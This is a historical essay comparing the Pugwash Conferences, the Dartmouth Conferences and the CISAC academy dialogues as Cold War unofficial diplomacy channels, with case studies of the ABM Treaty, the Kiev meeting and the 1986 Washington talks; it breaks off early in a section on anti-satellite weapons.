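# Pugwash compared with the Dartmouth Conferences and the CISAC dialogues

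## Pugwash: scientists from many countries

During the Cold War, Americans and Soviets without an official mandate met regularly to discuss nuclear weapons and other disputes. Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. Track II means unofficial talks between people from rival countries who speak for themselves, though they may have close ties to their governments. In Track 1.5 talks, some officials join in a private capacity. Participants in unofficial talks cannot sign treaties, but they can try out ideas without committing their governments and report what they heard when they return home.

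The United States and the Soviet Union had little official contact. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) note in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* that the Geneva meeting of July 1955 was the first between American and Soviet leaders since 1945. Two years later, the United Nations disarmament talks in London broke down. Scientists on the two sides had almost no opportunity to discuss security policy with each other.

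The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from many countries. The Dartmouth Conferences, which the magazine editor Norman Cousins started in 1960, brought together prominent American and Soviet citizens and later added small task forces on single subjects. The Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), which the US National Academy of Sciences founded in 1980, began meeting a Soviet counterpart group in 1981. People who set up unofficial dialogues on artificial intelligence, mostly between the United States and China, now cite these three standing channels as precedents, Pugwash far more often than the other two. The channels can be compared by who convened them, who attended, how many countries took part, what they discussed, what they published, how results reached governments, and who paid.

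### How the conferences worked

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb tested in the Pacific exploded with much more force than its designers expected. Fallout came down on a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone, and one of the crew died. The accident made fallout a public issue around the world and prompted new opposition to the bomb among scientists. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London. Nine of its eleven signatories, including Albert Einstein, were Nobel laureates. Only one signatory, the physicist Leopold Infeld from Poland, came from the Communist bloc. The signatories warned that the hydrogen bomb put the future of the human race in doubt, and they called on scientists to meet in conference.

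Russell and a few physicists, chiefly Joseph Rotblat and Cecil Powell in Britain and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France, organized the meeting. They planned to hold it in New Delhi in January 1957, but the Suez Crisis made travel too uncertain. They instead accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, to pay for everything if they met at his lodge in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries came in July 1957. Four were Soviet, according to *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), and others came from China, Japan, Poland and Australia.

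Participants came as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves", as Rotblat put it. A Continuing Committee ran Pugwash and chose the place, programme and guests for each conference. It had five members at first, from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. Nobody could join Pugwash, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another. From 1958 the committee encouraged scientists to form national groups, which sent it annual reports and a yearly contribution. There were ten such groups by 1962 and about thirty a decade later. The conferences also grew, with 175 delegates in London in 1962 and 223 from 47 countries in Munich in 1977.

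A typical conference lasted three to five days. Delegates read one another's papers in advance and argued about them in plenary sessions under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not say who said it. The organisers set aside small rooms for impromptu talks. Nuclear weapons were the main subject throughout: test bans, fallout, disarmament, and the problem of verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. The fifth conference, in August 1959, dealt with chemical and biological weapons, and in 1964 the organisers set up study groups on subjects such as European security.

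The sessions were closed, but after each meeting the organisers issued a public statement with findings and broad recommendations. They also mailed roughly 850 copies of the fuller proceedings to participants, heads of state and other interested people. Kraft and colleagues list three aims from the first meeting: to influence governments, to keep scientists in touch with one another, and to educate the public. Influence on governments depended mostly on whom the participants knew at home. In the early 1960s the US and British governments began to send scientific and policy advisers, which moved the conferences some way from Track II towards Track 1.5.

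### Money and suspicion

Eaton alone funded the first two conferences, and he paid for the fifth. His Cleveland office also did the clerical work. At the second conference, in Lac-Beauport, Canada, his assistant Betty Royon and a colleague processed nearly 1,000 pages of papers and proceedings.

This help also caused political trouble, which *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) traces in detail. Eaton was a friend of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and often said so. In a 1958 television interview he called American surveillance more extensive than Hitler's, and the chairman of the House Committee on Un-American Activities threatened him with a subpoena. In July 1960 he accepted the Lenin Peace Prize, a Soviet award, at a ceremony in Pugwash. He also ran other retreats at the lodge under the same name, and newspapers seldom distinguished them from the scientists' meetings. Critics in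 the United States already suspected a Communist front, and Eaton's publicity gave them material to support that charge.

The break with Eaton came that autumn, after a news agency quoted him as saying that "his" scientists would meet next in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. The three American members of the Continuing Committee, Eugene Rabinowitch, Bentley Glass and Harrison Brown, replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited. They wrote that Eaton had not initiated the conferences and had no say in their content. He could still come as a guest, but he would not pay for any more of them.

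The scientists needed money to be independent. They had already tried to do without Eaton at Baden, near Vienna, in the summer of 1959. Rotblat judged that meeting less effective than earlier ones, probably for lack of proper organisation, and weeks later the scientists were back at Eaton's lodge. During the 1960s the national science academy of each host country paid for the conference. This funding was steadier, but academies in Communist countries were hardly independent of the state.

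The second weakness was the Soviet delegation's close ties to its government. Kraft and Sachse point out that the Soviet members of the Continuing Committee belonged to their country's scientific and political elite and had direct links to the Kremlin, whereas Rotblat and Rabinowitch were political outsiders at home. Soviet officials controlled who could attend, watched the delegates, and hoped to use the conferences to promote Soviet foreign policy. According to an ISSF review forum, Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet Pugwash group in the 1960s, tried in one report to justify continued government support for it. In 1971, the American scholar Lawrence Scheinman doubted that Pugwash consistently qualified as non-governmental.

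Yet these ties also gave Pugwash its best access to people in power. A Soviet delegate could not speak entirely freely abroad, but his government might listen to him when he got home. The case for Pugwash's influence rests largely on that possibility.

### Why limit a defence?

The case concerns the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited weapons meant to shoot down incoming missiles. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a launch site for long-range missiles. In 1974 the two governments cut this to one site each, and the treaty stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

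It may seem odd to restrict a weapon that only protects people. American scientists gave two reasons. The first has to do with numbers.

This illustration uses invented figures. Suppose a country builds a defence that stops half of all warheads. A rival that wants 1,000 warheads to arrive then needs to build 2,000. In general, if the defence stops a fraction *p* of warheads, a rival that wants *A* of them to arrive must build *A* / (1 − *p*). But the rival does not know *p*, and cautious planners assume that the defence works well. If they assume it stops three-quarters, they build 4,000. If it actually stops half, 2,000 arrive, twice as many as before the defence was built.

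The second reason is that a defence unable to stop a full attack might still cope with the weaker, less coordinated retaliation of a country that has already been hit. When both sides have such defences, each has more to gain from striking first in a crisis, and each knows that the other does too.

### From Pugwash to a two-country group

American scientists developed this argument at home and brought it to the Soviets through Pugwash. In 1964, the year of the Pugwash conference at Udaipur in India, Millionshchikov heard the engineer Jack Ruina argue for a ban on missile defences. The Soviet side opposed the idea.

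By then some of the Americans were building a smaller forum. The American committee was officially the Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC), which is also the title of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to its archive. It is unrelated to the National Academy's later CISAC, and its members mostly called the project the Soviet-American Disarmament Study (SADS). Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who took part in all three channels compared here, chaired the committee from 1963, and the Ford Foundation funded it. Millionshchikov, as vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, secured Soviet cooperation. The first joint meeting was held off the record in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964, and missile defence was among its subjects.

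The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* is a confidential record of the meeting that SADS held in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967. The Pugwash group of the Soviet Academy hosted it. Besides Doty and Ruina, the seven Americans included Jerome Wiesner, formerly President Kennedy's science adviser, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, who became President Nixon's national security adviser thirteen months later. Ten Soviets took part in the discussion. Others sat at the back without speaking, some of them only from time to time.

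Doty opened by saying that his group's views on the strategic balance were close to those of the US administration, though the group's members spoke as individuals. The Americans then set out the argument about numbers, using their own country as an example. George Rathjens said that the new American multiple-warhead missiles were a response to Soviet missile defence, and perhaps an overreaction.

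The Soviets were not immediately persuaded. Anatoly Blagonravov thought that engineers would go on improving offensive missiles whatever the other side did about defence, though he granted that defences could affect the number of missiles. Aleksandr Shchukin said it was perfectly moral to want defence at any level of armament. He also sharply criticized the American proposal to keep defences "thin", saying that a defence too weak to affect the balance was a cobweb and would protect nobody.

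A change in the American position pleased the Soviets. At earlier meetings the Americans had asked for a ban on defences alone, but in a memorandum Wiesner now accepted the Soviet preference for discussing limits on offensive and defensive weapons together. Vladimir Khvostov said that this was very different from what he had heard at Udaipur, and Millionshchikov noted with satisfaction a shift in his colleagues' views. The clearest movement in this record is American, although accounts of Pugwash usually describe Americans teaching Soviets. The 1972 settlement also dealt with both kinds of weapons, pairing the ABM Treaty with an agreement on offensive arms.

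Vietnam took up the whole second day of the three-day meeting and part of the third, and several Soviets said little could improve while the war continued. Still, the group drew up a list of questions for further study. The first was whether the two countries could agree on limits to ABM defences. Millionshchikov thought it was too early to take the questions to his government, because he could not yet answer what its leaders would ask him. His colleague Vinogradov complained that no Pugwash proposal had yet been put into practice.

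### Did the scientists change Soviet policy?

Four and a half years later the Soviet government signed the treaty. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista made the fullest case that the scientists had helped to bring this about. On his account, Americans persuaded well-placed Soviet scientists that missile defences were dangerous, those scientists took the concern to their leaders, and the leaders agreed to limits partly for that reason. The scientists, or their superiors in the Academy, had access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, the prime minister and members of the government's arms control commission. At a conference in 1967 a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and political leaders heard of the disagreement. Government officials attended the Moscow meeting that December.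 Later, Soviet statements in public and in private gave the same strategic reasons for limits as the scientists had.

In 2022 Rani Martin, a researcher interested in whether philanthropists should pay for Track II talks, broke the argument into steps and graded the evidence for each.

| Step in the argument | Martin's grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The talks produced new policy ideas | No positive evidence | The Americans already had the argument |
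| The talks changed participants' minds | Strong | Millionshchikov's reported change of view during 1964 |
| Their minds would not have changed otherwise | Weak | Soviets could read American articles, but these argued from American interests |
| Participants carried the ideas to leaders and so changed policy | Weak | Good evidence of access, very little of actual advice |
| The talks spread information and built relationships | None for information, strong for relationships | Scientists came to trust each other, but governments did not use Pugwash to exchange plans |
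| Participants advanced a solution that both sides could accept | Weak | The treaty improved relations but did little directly to slow the arms race |

The "strong" grade for changed minds is based mainly on the testimony of two Americans who met Millionshchikov before and after his change of view and credited the change to informal meetings in between. The Moscow record makes that testimony a little harder to interpret. In December 1967 Millionshchikov recalled the Soviet refusal of 1964 without disowning it, and said that memories of the Second World War had made it impossible to propose a ban covering only defences to the Soviet public. He may have been persuaded and chosen his words with the silent observers in mind, or his American friends may have overestimated how much his view had changed.

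The weakest part of the argument is that the scientists influenced the Soviet decision to sign. Soviet leaders had other reasons to do so. They wanted an arms control success and better relations with Washington, and they could hear the case against missile defence from American officials. How much the scientists mattered depends mostly on what Soviet leaders believed about the technology. If their advisers had all concluded that missile defence would not work, the leaders gave up nothing of value and would have signed regardless of what the scientists said. If some advisers still expected it to work, as Evangelista thinks, the leaders needed a reason to forgo it, and the scientists' warning may have been decisive. Martin rates the two possibilities as about equally likely. Because of Soviet secrecy, documents may never settle the question.

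Critics raised several objections. One critic said Martin had picked the case for its success, which tells a funder little about Track II talks in general. Martin replied that the study was not meant to describe a typical dialogue, and that if most of the value of such work comes from a few large successes, it makes sense to ask how large the best of them was. The same critic also asked whether Pugwash was supposed to be necessary for the treaty, since the treaty also required the official negotiations and Kissinger's private channel to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Martin answered that it was not strictly necessary. The Pugwash talks were probably needed for the Soviets to propose extensive limits themselves and to be keen on them, but hard bargaining might have led to a treaty anyway, though Martin thought that unlikely.

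A stronger criticism is that Martin's conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Martin called the case a "proof of concept" that Track II can have very large effects, despite grading the evidence of influence on policy as weak and giving roughly even odds that the leaders would have agreed regardless. Those odds support only the more modest claim that unofficial talks may have swayed leaders who were already inclined to agree. Kubbig (1998) is similarly restrained, calling the Pugwash scientists icebreakers but stressing the limits of their conferences.

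However much credit these contacts deserve for persuading the Soviets about missile defence, a good part belongs to SADS. Evangelista's own evidence suggests that contact outside the main conferences was crucial, and the detailed argument took place between two delegations. At the end of the Moscow meeting, one participant remarked that two-country talks had been far more productive than larger ones, and Millionshchikov took this to be the consensus. The large conferences had earlier given American and Soviet scientists a way to meet and a reason to trust one another. The two forums also remained connected. According to the archive guide of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a Pugwash conference at Sochi ended on 29 October 1969, and the two-country talks resumed in Moscow the next day.

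## Dartmouth: prominent citizens from two countries

The Dartmouth Conferences involved only Americans and Soviets from the start. Most delegates were not scientists. They discussed the whole relationship between their countries, including trade and regional wars, whereas Pugwash concentrated on nuclear weapons.

Norman Cousins, editor of the American weekly *Saturday Review*, had helped found the antinuclear group SANE and believed that only a world government could secure peace. In mid-1959 he went to Moscow and proposed to the Soviet Peace Committee that prominent citizens of the two countries meet to discuss how to prevent a nuclear war. Philip Stewart writes in *Six Decades of US-Russia Citizen Dialogue* (2021) that Cousins went with President Eisenhower's blessing. In another version, Cousins consulted Eisenhower only afterwards, and Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *International Amity*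 (1975) credits the idea to Eisenhower.

The Peace Committee answered to the Communist Party's Central Committee and had never organised a meeting with Americans who were not pro-Soviet. Its leaders doubted that the party would agree, but approval came in October 1959. Alice Bobrysheva, who interpreted at the first conference, was convinced that Khrushchev had intervened personally.

### The first meeting and its rules

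Ten Soviets came to Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire, for a week beginning on 28 October 1960. The playwright Aleksandr Korneichuk led the delegation, which included a composer, a film director, a radiologist and a Baptist church leader. Among the Americans were the choreographer Agnes de Mille, the lawyer Grenville Clark and the economist Walt Rostow, an aide to John F. Kennedy, whose presidential campaign was in its last days. A few of the Americans were specialists, such as George Kennan, a former ambassador to Moscow, and Jerome Wiesner, who later took part in SADS.

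Stewart writes that Cousins chose such a mixture to break down the Soviet picture of Americans as imperialists. Bobrysheva thought it worked. During a harsh argument about disarmament, Clark said that Americans would never forget how many lives the Soviet people had lost fighting fascism. Everyone stood in silence and then applauded, and Bobrysheva remembered the tone of the discussions changing afterward.

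The two sides had negotiated the rules that spring. Everyone would take part as a private citizen, whatever office they held, although the word "private" meant little in the Soviet Union. The talks would be off the record and last at least five days, which left time for meals, walks and tennis. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *U.S.-Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960) lists five subjects, including arms control, the economic development of poorer countries and the role citizens should play in foreign policy. Afterwards the delegates published a short joint statement in which they said little more than that such meetings were useful and that they would hold another.

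The Ford Foundation paid for the American delegates and the meeting itself. One of its officials helped plan the conference and another took part. The organisers also consulted the State Department about their plans. The *New York Times* expected some readers to suspect that the Soviets were fooling another group of Americans, and it answered them by listing Kennan, Rostow and other well-known delegates. Pugwash had a harder time dispelling that suspicion, with Cyrus Eaton as its patron.

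Other institutions later took over most of this work. From 1970 the Kettering Foundation, a research foundation in Ohio, was mainly responsible on the American side. It ran the conferences and, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Off the Record*, published the substance of the talks. In Moscow, Georgy Arbatov's institute for the study of the United States joined the Peace Committee as an organiser. Soviet delegations became less varied after the first few conferences, with many members from policy institutes such as Arbatov's. This put the Americans in touch with people whose job was to advise the Soviet leadership.

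### Andover, October 1962

The third conference opened on 21 October 1962 at Phillips Academy in Andover, Massachusetts. The next evening President Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would stop further shipments of weapons. The delegates went on meeting until 27 October. Khrushchev agreed the next day to remove the missiles.

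Stewart writes that the week confirmed the value of the conferences for many participants. Citizens of both countries had kept talking when their governments might have gone to war. But they had no authority to negotiate. Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the crisis through letters and a secret meeting between the president's brother Robert and the Soviet ambassador, and nothing suggests that the discussions at Andover affected the terms.

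Cousins recalled, in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Dartmouth Gives Its Name to U.S.-Soviet Understanding*, that the conference's discussions led directly to his becoming an unofficial go-between for Khrushchev, Pope John XXIII and Kennedy. In his telling, Félix Morlion, a Catholic priest who visited Andover, suggested bringing in the pope. Cousins's mission won the release of a Catholic bishop the Soviets had long imprisoned. He also sent the White House a 16-page draft for Kennedy's June 1963 speech on peace. The final text included some of his language, according to American University's *Norman Cousins JFK's Historic Peace Speech*, and the speech helped prepare the way for the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

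The conference probably gave Cousins the opening, but what he did with it depended on his own standing. He had known Eisenhower since the 1940s and could get a hearing from Kennedy and Khrushchev. The other delegates at Andover did not come away with missions of this kind, and an organiser who copied the conference without someone of Cousins's standing could not expect one.

### Kiev and the Kosygin interview

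By the fifth conference, in 1969, the organisers explicitly aimed to influence policy, which they had not done at first. Meetings with officials became a regular part of the programme, and the American delegates several times received official briefings before they left.

The sixth conference, held in Kiev in July 1971, is unusually well documented because Senator Frank Church attended it and reported to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He and Mark Hatfield were the first US senators to take part. The Soviet delegation included men from the foreign trade ministry's research institute and the state planning commission, so the meeting was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II. The main subjects were trade, the environment and the United Nations.

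Hatfield found the formal sessions disappointing. Soviet speakers routinely began by denouncing American imperialism. He had hoped that the environment would be an easier subject, but Evgenii Fedorov, who ran the Soviet weather service, opened by saying that pollution would end when every country became socialist. Hatfield replied with a complaint about Soviet trawlers off the coast of Oregon. They eventually agreed that the American environmental scientist Thomas Malone would return to work with Soviet specialists. Hatfield also noticed that the Soviets were more flexible at meals. By the early 1980s the delegates had partly solved the problem by confining the denunciations, which they called "dumping," to the first hour of a session.

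After the conference, Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister, met four of the Americans in Moscow for nearly two and a half hours. According to Church's *Interview with Kosygin* (1971), Kosygin made only general statements about arms control, which official negotiators were already discussing, but was much more specific about trade. He suggested that an American company could supply the equipment for a copper mine in Siberia and be paid in copper. He added, with a slight smile, that the United States listed copper as a strategic material not to be traded with the Soviet Union.

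David Rockefeller, the chairman of Chase Manhattan Bank, proposed a pilot project, a plan from a Dartmouth committee on trade, or talks between the two governments. Kosygin left the choice to the Americans but insisted that any proposal have the full approval of the US government, because he did not want officials to overrule it later. He told Rockefeller which Soviet agency to approach first.

The conference gave a banker access to the head of the Soviet government and a practical next step, but it could not give Kosygin the approval he wanted. The two governments signed a trade agreement in October 1972, but they had their own reasons for wanting one, and Church's record does not show that the Kiev meeting helped.

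### Smaller groups that met more often

At the ninth conference, in 1975, delegates suggested setting up task forces to meet between the main conferences. These groups began to meet regularly in the early 1980s and soon accounted for most of the activity. *Breaking Down US-Russian Distrust With Time, Talk, and Meals* (2016), a participant's article in Defense One, describes the October 2016 session as the 146th Dartmouth meeting. Only 22 of those meetings were main conferences.

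Paul Doty, who had chaired the American side of SADS, led the arms control task force with Arbatov. It met 15 times in the ten years from 1983 and largely followed the subjects of the official negotiations. Arbatov attended the 1986 Reykjavik summit as a member of the Soviet delegation and afterwards gave the group copies of the Soviet proposals. An economic task force met only once, in 1988, but its American members helped the Soviets who were drafting a law on joint ventures.

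The regional conflicts task force lasted longest. Its first leaders, in 1982, were Yevgeny Primakov, later Russia's prime minister, and Harold Saunders, a former US assistant secretary of state who had helped negotiate the Camp David accords between Egypt and Israel. It met twice a year, and its membership changed less than that of the main conferences. Saunders came to think this continuity mattered a great deal, because people who expected to see each other again in six months did not have to restate their governments' positions every time and could begin to analyse why a conflict persisted.

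### Sustained Dialogue

Saunders turned this experience into a method, Sustained Dialogue, for repeated meetings of the same people from opposing sides. It has five stages:

1. People from each side decide to take part. This can be slow, because their own side may regard talking to the enemy as disloyal.
2. They describe their grievances and how the groups in the conflict relate to one another, and then choose the problems that matter most.
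3. They examine those problems closely and decide on a general direction for change.
4. They plan a series of steps. They list the obstacles, what might overcome each one, and who would have to act.
5. They find ways to carry out the plan, through officials they know or through organisations of their own.

Participants may return to an earlier stage when circumstances change. The main difference from an ordinary negotiation is that they spend the first half of the process on the relationship rather than on bargaining over terms. Saunders saw this as one part of what he called a multilevel peace process. A National Academies Press chapter on the subject argues that governments have to reach agreements, but citizens must also rebuild the ties between communities.

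The task force tried the method in Tajikistan, where civil war broke out in 1992, soon after independence from the Soviet Union. In March 1993 its American and Russian members began mediating discussions between Tajiks from both sides of the war. This Inter-Tajik Dialogue began about a year before the official UN-mediated peace talks, and some of its members later served on the negotiating delegations. The two sides signed a peace agreement in June 1997. Members of the dialogue later founded an organisation that held local and regional discussions of everyday problems. The task force withdrew in 2005.

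The order of events and the overlap in membership make it plausible that the dialogue helped the official talks. But Russia and Iran were also pressing the two sides to settle, and it is hard to say how much later peace would have come without the dialogue. The same method, Sustained Dialogue, was less successful in the dispute between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. A group from both countries met twelve times between 2001 and 2007 and produced a framework for a settlement, but neither government adopted it.

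### How much did Dartmouth influence?

Most of the evidence comes from people who took part in the conferences or paid for them. The main history is James Voorhees's *Dialogue Sustained* (2002). Voorhees was an associate of the Kettering Foundation, which published the book jointly with the US Institute of Peace, and two veterans of the conference, including Saunders, helped draw its lessons. Stewart directed the American side and attended for half a century, and Kettering published his books too. These ties don't make the accounts false, and they gave the writers access to records and memories that an outsider would struggle to obtain, but the writers had little reason to look hard for failures.

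Independent assessments of Dartmouth are scarce. The arms control specialist Rose Gottemoeller reviewed *Dialogue Sustained* in 2004, but a book review is not a separate investigation. Nobody seems to have made as detailed a case for Dartmouth as Evangelista made for the Pugwash scientists.

The claims are also hard to test. The publisher of *Dialogue Sustained* says that the conference's impact "can never be measured precisely, but it was substantial". Stewart says that no one expected the conference to influence policy directly and that the aim was to shape the ideas around policy. Almost any later improvement in relations would be consistent with that kind of influence.

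Being useful to officials is a more modest achievement than changing a government's mind, but there is better evidence for it. In 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, suggested points for the American delegates to stress. Voorhees, in *The Value of Dialogue Between Adversaries* (2015), gives Haig and Primakov as examples of people who used Dartmouth to test ideas, and he describes the conference as a ready-made back-channel. But delegates who carry a minister's points are speaking less for themselves, even if they attend as private citizens under the rules.

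### Revival and silence

The main conferences stopped in 1990. Relations had improved, and many people thought governments could now talk directly. Yuri Shafranik, a former Russian energy minister, calls the next 24 years a "standby" in his foreword to Stewart's *Six Decades of US-Russia Citizen Dialogue*. The task force on regional conflicts continued. From 2003 to 2008, Kettering also tried a version in which ordinary citizens discussed the relationship in local forums across both countries.

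In 2014, after Russia seized Crimea and much official contact stopped, Kettering proposed reviving the full conference. Both delegations sought high-level support from their governments. Shafranik says in the foreword to Stewart's *Breaking Barriers in United States-Russia Relations* (2020) that representatives of Russia's "highest authorities" asked him to lead the Russian side. According to a delegate's count in the Anchorage Daily News (2015), 23 Americans and 20 Russians attended the March 2015 session in Suzdal. Kettering paid for the Americans. Peter Levine, who was a Kettering trustee, acknowledges in *citizen diplomacy* that the delegates to these conferences were never typical citizens.

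The delegates at Suzdal recommended restoring military contacts between Russia and NATO and strengthening limits on conventional arms in Europe, but the governments did neither. The conference had more success with practical projects. Shafranik lists cooperation in cancer treatment, heart surgery and the health of mothers and children. In 2018 the delegates passed their recommendations to a senior official, hoping to influence the coming summit between Presidents Trump and Putin, according to *Amid growing tensions with Russia, a push for meaningful dialogue* by Linda Feldmann, a journalist who was also a delegate.

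The latest session on public record took place over Zoom in June 2021, a week before Presidents Biden and Putin met. *How US-Russian citizens' diplomacy caught fire* (2021) gives Feldmann's view that the most fruitful work was among librarians, doctors, religious leaders and a new group of firefighters. Eight months after the session, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. No later session has come to light, nor has any announcement that the series has ended. The Kettering Foundation, its long-time sponsor, has turned to problems at home, and its *Kettering Annual Report 2025* (2026) is largely about defending democracy in the United States.

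## CISAC: two national academies

The US National Academy of Sciences and the Soviet Academy of Sciences had exchanged visiting scientists since 1959, under a series of agreements described in the National Academies' *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy*. In January 1980 the Soviet government banished the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from Moscow. The American academy protested by suspending all joint symposia, seminars and new projects for six months. According to *US academy suspends exchanges with Soviet Union*, a 1980 news report in *Nature*, the first meeting affected was a laser conference in Arizona, to which the organisers had invited 20 Americans and 15 Soviets.

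In May, with the suspension still in force, the academy founded CISAC. It had 16 members, and its chairman was Marvin Goldberger, a physicist and president of the California Institute of Technology. In June the academy proposed talks with the Soviet academy on security and disarmament. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 had cut off much of the contact between the two governments. The American academy was willing to give up ordinary scientific meetings in protest, but it wanted to discuss nuclear weapons because relations were so bad.

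Unlike Pugwash and Dartmouth, CISAC linked two permanent institutions that advised their governments on science. The National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues* exaggerates when it describes CISAC as a means of communication when no other channel existed, since Pugwash and Dartmouth were still meeting.

### Permission from the party

The Soviet academy needed the Communist Party's permission to accept. On 16 December 1980 five secretaries of the party's Central Committee voted to allow preliminary talks in Moscow the next month. Under their top-secret decision, the CPSU Central Committee's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (1980), the academy then had to propose a delegation and instructions for it, clear both with the party's science department and the Foreign Ministry, and send them to the Central Committee for confirmation. Copies went to the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and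 the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov.

This supervision continued after the talks began. Roald Sagdeev, a physicist who later led the Soviet group, recalled in Project Save the World's *When Soviet and American Scientists Worked Together* (2021) that delegates took advice from the Central Committee before they met the Americans. The Americans had no equivalent instructions, but they did talk to officials. Joshua Lederberg (1986), a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist on the American committee, wrote in his private notes that someone from the US arms control agency briefed him before one meeting.

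A Soviet delegate could still express a personal opinion, but the party had approved him and his instructions. The Americans were therefore hearing from people the Soviet leadership trusted, which made the talks worth having but limited what the Americans could learn.

### Rules, publications and money

Regular meetings began in June 1981. The economist Nikolai Inozemtsev led the Soviet side at first, followed by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov and then Sagdeev. The Americans were mostly scientists, with a few former officials. The Soviet delegations included scientists, policy analysts and sometimes a serving diplomat, which brought some sessions close to Track 1.5.

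Lederberg restated the rules in London in April 1989, according to minutes by the National Academy of Sciences (1989). Neither delegation represented its government or tried to work against it. Delegates would not announce what they had discussed or try to reach formal conclusions. Each paper expressed only its author's views, and any minutes were private.

In Moscow that October, the Soviets proposed making joint recommendations to the two governments. The Americans declined because CISAC did not allow any joint documents (National Academy of Sciences, 1989). But each side could report the discussions to its own government and recommend whatever it liked, which was the main way results reached officials.

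CISAC therefore issued no public statements like Pugwash's, but it did publish its own studies. *International Security & Arms Control Committee Celebrates 25th Anniversary* (Jeanloz and Harrington, 2005) lists them, including *Nuclear Arms Control* (1985), *Crisis Management in the Nuclear Age* (1987) and a 1991 study of how far the two countries could cut their arsenals. These were American reports, and the academy put them through its usual review. Because the talks themselves were secret, outsiders could check little about them until minutes of some meetings became available at the US National Library of Medicine.

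Less is known about CISAC's funding. In 1984 the MacArthur Foundation gave the American academy $3 million for ten years of work with Soviet and Chinese colleagues, according to the National Academies' *Perestroika and Expansion of Scientific Cooperation*. Investment earnings raised this to more than $5 million, but it is unclear how much went to CISAC. The Soviet academy depended on the state. The US government was later directly involved too. CBRNE Central, a trade news site, reported that the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency planned to pay the American academy for up to three dialogues a year with Russian and Chinese scientists on verifying nuclear treaties.

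### Washington, April 1986

The two groups met at the American academy on 1–3 April 1986, between the first two summits of President Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet Institute of Space Research, led one delegation. Wolfgang Panofsky, a particle physicist who had directed the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, led the other. Minutes by the National Academy of Sciences (1986) give five agenda items:

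1. Deep cuts in nuclear weapons, using reductions of 50 percent as examples.
2. Biological weapons.
3. Problems of verification caused by new kinds of nuclear weapons and the missiles or aircraft that carry them.
4. Missile defence, including which activities were permitted and the uses of outer space.
5. The balance of military forces in Europe.

On the first item, the delegates agreed that missiles with many warheads were destabilising. Such a missile is a tempting target because an attacker can destroy all its warheads with one or two of his own.

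They found cruise missiles harder. These are small pilotless aircraft that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the two versions look much alike, so a treaty that banned only the nuclear version would be hard to verify. Andrei Kokoshin, a military analyst at Georgy Arbatov's institute in Moscow, said he did not know how the official negotiators in Geneva were handling this. He doubted that even on-site inspectors could reliably tell the two apart, and thought that inspection would need more people than any budget could support.

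Panofsky thought the governments could either negotiate a way to verify the difference or ban all cruise missiles, or at least all ground-launched ones. He asked which the Soviet Union wanted. Kokoshin replied that he personally would ban the whole class, which would solve the problem permanently, although both sides would lose promising conventional weapons.

The exchange is a good example of what unofficial talks can do. Kokoshin could tell the Americans that a well-placed Soviet analyst would give up conventional missiles to make a treaty easier to verify, though he could not say what his government would accept. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned ground-launched cruise missiles within its range limits, whatever warhead they carried. But official negotiators had been working on the same problem, and the minutes do not show that Kokoshin's remark influenced them.

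He may also have been too pessimistic about inspection. In 1989 Velikhov arranged for American scientists to measure the radiation from a nuclear-armed cruise missile on a Soviet warship in the Black Sea. A neutron detector on a Soviet helicopter picked up the warhead from about 70 metres away. The experiment came out of contacts between groups of American and Soviet scientists outside CISAC.

The delegates disagreed more openly about chemical weapons. V. I. Ustinov, a Foreign Ministry official, said that the Soviet Union would declare its production sites in advance, dismantle them, and accept on-site inspection when necessary, and that only small details remained. Paul Doty thought that these details included the central problem. Inspectors could watch a declared factory close, but Doty saw no way for them to find an undeclared stockpile.

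He compared the negotiations to crossing a stream from rock to rock. The Soviets thought the last step to the bank was short, and the Americans thought it was long. Ustinov's optimism surprised Spurgeon Keeny, a former American negotiator, who sided with Doty. Lederberg suggested that some risk of cheating might be acceptable under a treaty if each side kept its defences against chemical attack, because a cheated country would not be helpless. The delegates did not settle the matter but identified where the two sides differed. Doty proposed that they return to the matter briefly at every meeting.

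### Who deserves the credit?

The most specific claim for CISAC's influence concerns weapons that destroy satellites. Early in 1983, Velikhov discussed a possible ban on them with Richard Garwin, an American physicist, and others at a CISAC meeting. That August, the Soviet government declared a unilateral moratorium on testing them. Frank von Hippel wrote in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) that the discussions "helped persuade" it to do so.

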